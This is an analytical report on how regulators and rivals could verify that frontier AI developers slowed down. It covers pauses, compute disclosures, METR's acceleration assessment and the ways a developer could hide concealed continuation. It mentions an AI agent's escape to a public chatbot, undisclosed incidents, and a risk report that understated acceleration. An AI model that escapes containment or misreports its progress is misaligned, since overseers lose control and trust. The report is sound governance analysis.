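A two-week wait delays progress several times as much as a six-week postponement, because the wait recurs with every new model and each late model is then late in helping to build the next. The postponement happens only once, and Anthropic's researchers and existing models keep working during it, so the postponed run can use whatever they find. If dangerous capabilities were a year away, a three-day delay would mean Anthropic was progressing at about 99% of its earlier pace.

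The forecasters think the six-week figure is slightly low, and they have doubts about the others too. The figures for waiting periods are medians of wide distributions. Those for the 60-to-90-day wait also rest on assumptions the forecasters consider generous, that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. The 14-day estimate assumes that the company keeps the rule throughout takeoff, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Anthropic has committed to an experiment covering models that advance the frontier, so the real effect could be smaller.

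The estimate also doesn't measure what Anthropic said it wanted. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may have been worthwhile even if it barely changed when the next capability arrived, but it would still be poor evidence of slowing.

### Who found the pauses meaningful

The companies stressed that the pauses set them back. Amodei had called six weeks very substantial, and OpenAI wrote that its own pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both claims concern the companies' position against rivals, so neither contradicts the forecast.

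Outside observers were less impressed. Lifland thought the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful as practice, but he wanted AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiated with China, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls the standard of safety that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He adds that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways outsiders cannot see. Any postponed run could be a forced choice of this kind, because a company might present a delay it could not avoid as restraint.

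BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* reports that experts who spoke to a Russian business radio station doubted that OpenAI was willing to give its competitors time, and suspected that publicity was part of the motive. President Trump objected to any slowdown, and Condon quotes him telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

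The sceptics are probably right that the pauses had little effect on capabilities. The two OpenAI pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year, and stopped only part of its research. But the suspicion that the pauses were for publicity does not show that they never happened. A false announcement would have required everyone who worked on the runs to stay silent.

### What the American notices would have recorded

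If the rule BIS proposed in 2024 had been in force and all the runs in question had exceeded 10^26 operations, companies would have sent notices on 15 July and 15 October, each covering the following six months.

Anthropic's run would have appeared in both the July notice, which would have covered plans up to 15 January, and the October notice, which would have covered plans up to 15 April. Both periods include late November, when the run was planned, and the first half of January, so Anthropic would have reported the same planned activity whether or not it intended to wait. If the run had slipped to late January, it would have fallen outside the July period, but Anthropic would have filed that notice months earlier, and the rule did not require it to correct a notice when its plans changed. The run would have dropped out of the October notice only if Anthropic had decided before 15 October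 to delay it by more than four and a half months.

OpenAI's pauses would not have appeared in the notices either. The summer pause and the September halt both fell between the two notices, and OpenAI had resumed training two weeks before the October notice was due. It would have kept listing its largest reinforcement learning run as long as it still planned to start it within six months. The reinforcement learning might not have needed a notice at all if OpenAI treated it as a separate run and each run stayed below 10^26 operations.

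BIS could have learned more by sending questions after the October notice, with answers due within 30 days. If BIS had asked at once, OpenAI's answers would have been due on 14 November and could have confirmed the dates of the September halt a few days before the company published them. If Anthropic had not yet decided to wait by mid-November, it could truthfully have answered then that its run was due to start later that month.

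Still, the notices would have helped answer doubts about whether Anthropic had a run to postpone, since it gave no public start date before announcing the delay. An October notice would have shown BIS that Anthropic planned such a run within six months, but not that the run was due in November. BIS also could not have shared this information with Anthropic's rivals.

### What the European documents would record

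The EU notice does not have to include a start date, and a developer does not have to correct it if it reschedules a run. If Anthropic had already estimated the size of its next run, its notice would not change. If it had not, it would submit the notice later, and the Commission would have no earlier plan to compare it with. OpenAI's pauses interrupted later training of models whose lifecycle had already begun, so the pauses would not require new notices.

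The technical file for a released model could contain a faint sign of OpenAI's pauses. It gives training time in days and in chip-days, each to one significant figure. Suppose a model needs 60 days on 50,000 chips, or 3 × 10^6 chip-days, and the developer pauses training midway for two weeks. The chip-days stay the same because the chips do no training during the pause, but the run takes 74 days, so the file would give 70 instead of 60. The AI Office would calculate an average of about 43,000 chips and could not tell that the developer had used 50,000 and paused. If training had needed 100 days, the file would give 100 with or without the pause, because 114 also rounds to 100. The developer describes the period it measured, so it could also leave out the days when training had stopped.

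The run that OpenAI abandoned in September would probably leave even less trace in the file. The EU count covers computing that contributes to the finished model. If OpenAI discarded everything the model had learned in that run and started again, the run contributed nothing except lessons for its staff. Its operations would drop out of the total, and the file would describe only the new run. The file would also omit Anthropic's delay, because a delay before training begins adds no training time.

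Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office might have learned of the September halt through an incident report. If the escape counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have owed a report within five days, by 25 September, the day it told the public. But OpenAI could have argued that the duty did not apply, since the agent reached a public chatbot and, as far as the company has disclosed, did no damage. The company also considered the escape less serious than the earlier incidents. Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident, so it would not lead to a report.

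The Code's forecasts of when a developer will reach its next level of capability would barely reflect these pauses. Six weeks would be hard to detect in a range of several months, and a shift of two or three days would be too small for any forecast to show. The Commission's questions were more likely to reveal a pause. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed in their safety practices since the summer's incidents, and OpenAI could hardly have answered honestly without mentioning its pauses. But those questions were part of an investigation into break-ins, and an uneventful delay like Anthropic's would not have started one.

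### What California's reports would record

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes. California law did not require OpenAI to publish a transparency report on the model during the delay. Anthropic will have to publish one when it releases its next model, but can leave out when pretraining began.

The pauses are most likely to appear in the confidential summaries of internal use. OpenAI had concluded in August that Astra might be critically capable of cyberattacks, and was still using it internally. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so a careful assessment of that quarter would discuss Astra and might well list the pauses among the precautions. But OpenAI could instead have reported stronger safeguards without mentioning that training had stopped, and only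 a few state officials would read the summary either way.

Incident reports would add little, because Cal OES decided that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, and the September escape was milder. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit also raises doubt about how much companies disclose. It alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). If that is right, outsiders knew about roughly a third of the events that might have justified a pause.

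SB 53's ban on false safety claims makes the announcements more believable, because both companies presented their pauses as ways to make dangerous models safer. Anthropic could also write the 14-day wait into its published safety framework, which would let the state enforce it. But a company that is still testing an idea has good reason not to make it legally binding.

The table sets out the routine documents under each regime, leaving aside investigations and follow-up questions.

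| | OpenAI, summer pause | OpenAI, September halt | Anthropic, six-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed BIS notices | Same planned runs | Over before the October notice | Same planned run in July and October |
| EU notice | No change | No change | No change, or a later first notice |
| EU technical file | Perhaps a longer training time | Perhaps a longer training time, without the abandoned run | Nothing |
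| California's public reports | Nothing until release | Nothing until release | Nothing until release |
| California's internal-use summaries | Perhaps a mention | Perhaps a mention | Perhaps a mention |

### What a rival could check

A rival would see none of the confidential documents, so almost everything it knew about the three slowdowns would come from the companies' own statements. Suppose it initially put the probability that Anthropic had postponed its run at 50%. A company that had postponed a run might announce it 90% of the time, and one that had not might falsely claim it 10% of the time. The second figure is low because many employees would know the truth and investors could sue, since Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier. The announcement would then raise the rival's estimate to 90%. But even if the rival were nearly certain of the postponement, it might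 still conclude from Lifland's figures that Anthropic was moving at almost the same pace as before.

The 14-day wait would matter more to a rival but is harder to see. Anthropic's access records should show when it finished training each model and when its capability researchers first used it, so an insider could check the rule by comparing the two dates. The METR evaluators who have employee-like access at Anthropic might be able to do this, but a rival could not. None of the laws requires Anthropic to report either date.

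Releases are public but hard to interpret. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, yet by 18 November it had placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" tier for AI self-improvement. A rival could think that the pauses had barely slowed OpenAI, or that the model would have been ready in October without them. It would need to know OpenAI's original schedule to tell which was true.

OpenAI has offered one new measure. It has decided to publish how its models' perplexity scores have changed over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks*, and it wants developers to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached an agreed limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

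perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct word or piece a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. A dated series of these scores would come closer to measuring the pace of improvement than any figure the three laws require, provided that it included unreleased models and someone outside the company checked it.

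A published series of perplexity scores would reveal some slowdowns better than others. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so if Anthropic published such a series, a delayed pretraining run should appear as a delayed improvement. Reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to solve problems and does little to improve its prediction of ordinary text, so OpenAI's scores might have looked much the same whether it stopped that training for two weeks or six months.

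## Evidence of pace from outside these laws

In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal records to measure how fast the company's models were improving. No law required Anthropic to allow this. METR found that the company had sped up, but similar records could also show that a developer had slowed.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Anthropic had invited the researchers in while it prepared to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with staff (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models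 About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR had access to much more information than any of the three laws would supply. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Those dates make it possible to place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

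METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. This is the most serious gap for judging a slowdown, because a company that says it has moved chips from capabilities to safety research is making a claim about that division.

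### How fast the models were improving

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those whose results a program or language model can grade. The evidence is less informative about open-ended work.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025:

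speedup = yearly gain since October 2025 ÷ yearly gain from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. All these estimates indicate acceleration, but its size is much less certain.

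Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Newer, unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. An official with only the EU's technical files or California's transparency reports would not have had the evidence from those models.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was perhaps the biggest, but METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If METR is right, even accurate training compute figures would have stayed on their old trend while the pace of progress doubled.

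Developers more often publish how much AI speeds up their staff than how fast their models are improving. In informal internal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the models could still be improving only twice as fast. Its argument is about effective compute, the product of training compute and the quality of methods. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment.

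If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the pace of overall progress. If the two had contributed equally before, methods would have to improve three times as fast, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2. Faster researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speedup in methods is the square root of the speedup in labour. A threefold speedup in methods then needs a ninefold speedup in labour, and more as good ideas become harder to find.

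On these assumptions, and ignoring that ideas get harder to find, a 12-fold speedup for staff would make the models improve about 2.2 times as fast. If the company then kept its newest model from its researchers and their speedup halved to sixfold, the models would still improve about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a quarter slower than before. A large fall in a published staff speedup could therefore reflect a fairly small slowdown in how fast the models improve.

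### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

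Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because publishing a better training method would help rivals go faster. The reason is weaker for the speedup figure, since rivals could learn little from it about how to achieve the same speedup, and Anthropic did let METR publish it.

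Anyone who uses the result must therefore trust METR. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, though he wanted fewer of them, and suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the redacted material.

### What the August risk report had told the public

METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in August, and had access to a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

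METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The review agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier review by METR (2026), published in May, found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk.

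The August sentence may have been true, because 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic believed the real speedup was probably lower. But it would also be true of a developer with a speedup of 1.3, so a reader could not tell whether a company was close to its threshold or far below it. The summaries submitted under these laws can be just as imprecise, since neither California nor the EU's Code of Practice requires a number when a developer describes its internal use of a model.

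SB 53's ban on misleading safety claims would probably not have helped, because a company that gave its honest view of an uncertain estimate could rely on the good-faith exception. The EU is better placed in one respect, because its AI Office receives model reports almost entirely unredacted and could compare them with the public summaries. This comparison would help only with models on the European market, and only if someone at the AI Office recalculated the figures as METR did.

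### Evaluators who stay inside the company

METR's assessment lasted eleven weeks. Amodei wants a more permanent arrangement, and in September he called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

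Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. He argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR had itself disclosed those ties, and it also disclosed that one member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

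The objection about access is the strongest, because Anthropic dropped one of the checks and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. A bank, by contrast, cannot send its government supervisors away. Still, METR's published finding was embarrassing for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, so the arrangement produced information that the company might have preferred to keep quiet.

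Suppose evaluators with the same access had worked at Developer D throughout the nine months in which it postponed its run. Under concealed continuation, they should notice that researchers were using a new model and that the chips were still busy with experiments. They could also measure the pace. METR's estimate was 2, and it would not have been surprised by figures from 1.3 to 3, or about a third below to half above that estimate. If halving D's research also halved its pace, the same margin would put the evaluators' estimate between about 0.33 and 0.75 of the old pace. If D had continued at full speed, the range would be 0.65 to 1.5. These ranges overlap only slightly, so the evaluators would usually recognise a halving, but they could not reliably detect a cut of a fifth. They would also have fewer models to compare than METR did.

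If the evaluators would report a halving 85% of the time when D had really slowed and 10% of the time when it was trying to deceive them, the likelihood ratio would be 8.5. A rival that had already ruled out D continuing at its ordinary pace would raise its estimate of real slowing from 50% to about 89% after such a report. The evaluators' finding would also be public, unlike a confidential filing.

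### What a company tells its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is the document a company files before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Companies must state in these filings how much they spent on research and development in each period, which none of the three AI laws requires. Outsiders had previously relied on estimates such as Epoch AI's.

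The filing also covers Anthropic's plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing and to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Fortune reported that an updated filing on 2 November put all its future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Commitments this large show that a company is not planning for a long standstill, but they reveal little about how fast it will work over the next year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for the computing even if its customers leave. For the same reason, it would have to pay if it slowed its research.

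The filings also address a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when automation is a plausible cause. In early November the filing stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, an amended filing stated that Anthropic had met it, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not claim to have observed the doubling in its current models. Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

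Misstatements in these documents can cost a company far more than SB 53's fines. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, and a deliberate falsehood can be a crime. Once the shares are trading, the company files quarterly and annual reports, which its chief executive and finance chief must certify. An outside accounting firm audits the annual accounts.

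This liability protects investors, however, so a rival that slowed down because of a false filing would have no claim unless it had bought shares. Investors would also need to have lost money, and secretly faster research might not lower the share price until the deception came out. Forecasts are harder to attack than facts, because an honestly held expectation is not false just because it turns out wrong. Companies also have reason to mention every risk they can think of, since having disclosed a risk is a defence in a later lawsuit. A company therefore risks little by warning about acceleration, but it would risk much more by falsely claiming in its accounts that it had halved research spending.

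Research spending is still a rough sign of pace. Suppose Developer D is a listed company that pays $2 an hour for each of its 320,000 chips, so its research compute costs about $1.4 billion a quarter. Suppose also that staff and other research costs add $0.6 billion.

| What D does | Research computing | Staff and other costs | Reported research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves its research and uses the spare chips to serve customers | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
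| Halves its research and leaves the spare chips idle | $1.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Continues in secret | $1.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Continues in secret with chips that cost half as much per operation | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |

The table assumes that D charges idle research chips to research. It excludes the cost of paying staff in shares, which can swing widely around a stock market listing. Prices can also rise. Fortune reported that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which raise a company's spending without necessarily increasing its computing.

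Even so, the accounts would help a rival judge whether D had slowed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that reported research spending would fall by a third if D had slowed, and a 20% chance if it had continued in secret. Seeing that fall would raise the rival's estimate of the probability that D had slowed from 50% to 75%, because the likelihood ratio is 3. But the rival would get the figure only some weeks after each quarter ended, and METR's finding shows how the same spending could come to produce much faster progress.

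### Reports on all research compute

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report what they use their computing power for and that outside auditors check the reports. It argues that nearly every way of slowing down, short of switching off the chips, depends on these checked reports. For example, a company could use unmonitored chips to break a rule that keeps new models away from researchers, even though the rule doesn't mention computing.

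Larsen and Dean set out how the reports would work:

- The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the person responsible, the type of chip and the time, and in most cases the model or data involved.
- It converts the hours on different chips into one unit and sorts the jobs, using AI and people, into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. A job that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities.
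- It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, which it picks at random in proportion to their computing.
- The auditor verifies the report.

The same reports would make a cap on capabilities research enforceable. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting this research to 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think even that would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable. Their group also estimated the effect of Anthropic's postponement at two to three days, so the comparison between the two estimates is more reliable than either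 one alone.

To judge a cap on the share of computing used for capabilities research, outsiders also need to know the company's total computing. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 19%. If its total computing tripled over the next year, 19% of the new total would equal 57% of the old one, nearly as much as before. The company would still be doing less than a third of the research it could have done without the cap. But if it published only percentages, a rival might think its research had shrunk by 70%.

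Reports of this kind would distinguish real slowing by D from concealed continuation better than anything in the three laws. Suppose D uses as much computing to serve customers as it does for research, and all its research counts as capabilities research. The published share would be 50% if D secretly continued at the same pace, and 25% if it halved its research and moved the spare chips to customers. To hide that it had continued, D would have to falsify the report.

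Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about computing that is missing from the company's own records, for instance because it happens at another firm, and about capabilities research under another label, neither of which requires an outright lie. The random sample of projects partly addresses mislabelling. If a tenth of the computing outside capabilities research were mislabelled, the chance that none of the 30 descriptions came from that tenth would be about 4% (0.9 to the power of 30). A reader would still have to recognise a disguised project from its description. Research disguised as customer traffic might be harder to find, because under some customers' contracts the company keeps no transcripts.

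With stricter auditing, they think the error could be limited to about 6% even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of all D's computing, D could hide 1.2 × 10^27 operations a year, enough for about a dozen experiments just below the American threshold. It could not hide 5 × 10^27 operations, the difference between a developer that had slowed and one that was concealing its pace. If audits would show a halving 90% of the time when D had slowed and 5% of the time when it had not, the rival's estimate of the chance that D had slowed would rise from 50% to about 95%. With the basic method, a halving might appear nearer 30% of the time when D had not slowed, and the estimate would rise only to 75%.

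Trade secrets are a serious objection to the logs, which would identify datasets and code, but only the auditor would need to see them. The published shares are less sensitive, though fortnightly figures could show rivals when a large run began. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* weakens the trade-secret objection, because the company chose to publish a snapshot of how it allocates its computing, along with measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic also wants embedded evaluators to monitor such measures. Before a rival could rely on the snapshot, an evaluator would need to complete the check of the compute split that Anthropic dropped in METR's assessment.

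The reports would also cost money. Sorting a large company's jobs requires judgement about many mixed projects, and an auditor needs staff who understand both accounting and AI research. A cap would be a much greater burden, because the company gives up research that its competitors might continue. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States could bear this burden, since its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing as China, and a company under a cap can still use its chips to serve customers. That does not help a company that accepts a cap alone.

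### Reports when training or internal use begins

Amodei's November essay, as quoted by Lifland, proposes a different trigger. Companies would have to complete risk assessments each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. The assessments would have to cover alignment, monitoring and security, and companies would publicly disclose serious incidents attributed to the model. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check that safety practices worked as the company described.

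An assessment at the start of training would have the same weakness as the notices BIS proposed, because D would file it in February whether it had slowed or continued in secret.

Internal use is a better trigger. Under concealed continuation, D's researchers start using an unreleased model during the nine months, and D would owe an assessment then. California's quarterly summaries could also mention such a model, but they depend on what the developer chooses to assess and describe, whereas Amodei's version would require an assessment once internal use began. If the law also kept new models out of capabilities research for the 60 to 90 days he suggests, the date on the assessment would show when that waiting period began.

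D could still argue that its model was not "new" or not "frontier". It might train the model with slightly less than 10^26 operations, or improve the old one in steps that each looked minor. Suppose D would file an assessment 70% of the time if it were concealing its work. If it had slowed, it might still file one 5% of the time, because it had finished a model just before slowing. An official who initially thought it 50% likely that D had slowed would raise that estimate to about 76% after seeing no assessment, or lower it to about 7% after seeing one. Embedded evaluators would make a missing assessment stronger evidence of slowing, because they could see which models D's staff were using.

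Rivals would benefit less, because the proposal requires companies to disclose incidents publicly but does not clearly require them to publish the assessments. Companies would object to publishing, since the start date and abilities of an unreleased model are among their most closely guarded secrets. They could also object to the work, because they update models often and would have to repeat the assessment for each new one. A short form giving the model's date, training compute and scores on a fixed set of tests would take much less work than a full risk report and would be better evidence of pace. METR's experience with the August report suggests that an outsider should check the figures behind the company's conclusions.

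In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, AI Futures Project forecasters elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on research compute to be similar to or slightly better than a rule that makes a company do its research with older models. They expect the cap to slow development at once and the rule to bring more lasting benefits, and they would ideally combine both. The two also complement each other for verification, because compute reports would expose experiments that involve no new model, and assessments of internal use would expose a new model that needs little compute.

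### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, have an internal team test those controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

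The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The auditors report to the company's own directors. As Mascellino describes it, the two-page text does not call for reporting training compute, research compute, the use of unreleased models or plans to slow down, either to the government or to other companies.

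Developer D could sign the accord and honour it fully while continuing development in secret. Its auditor would check whether D's controls on dangerous behaviour worked, and those controls might work well on a model that no outsider knew about. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could add a common report on computing or internal use without waiting for Congress. The auditors could then check that report, since they would already be inside the companies.
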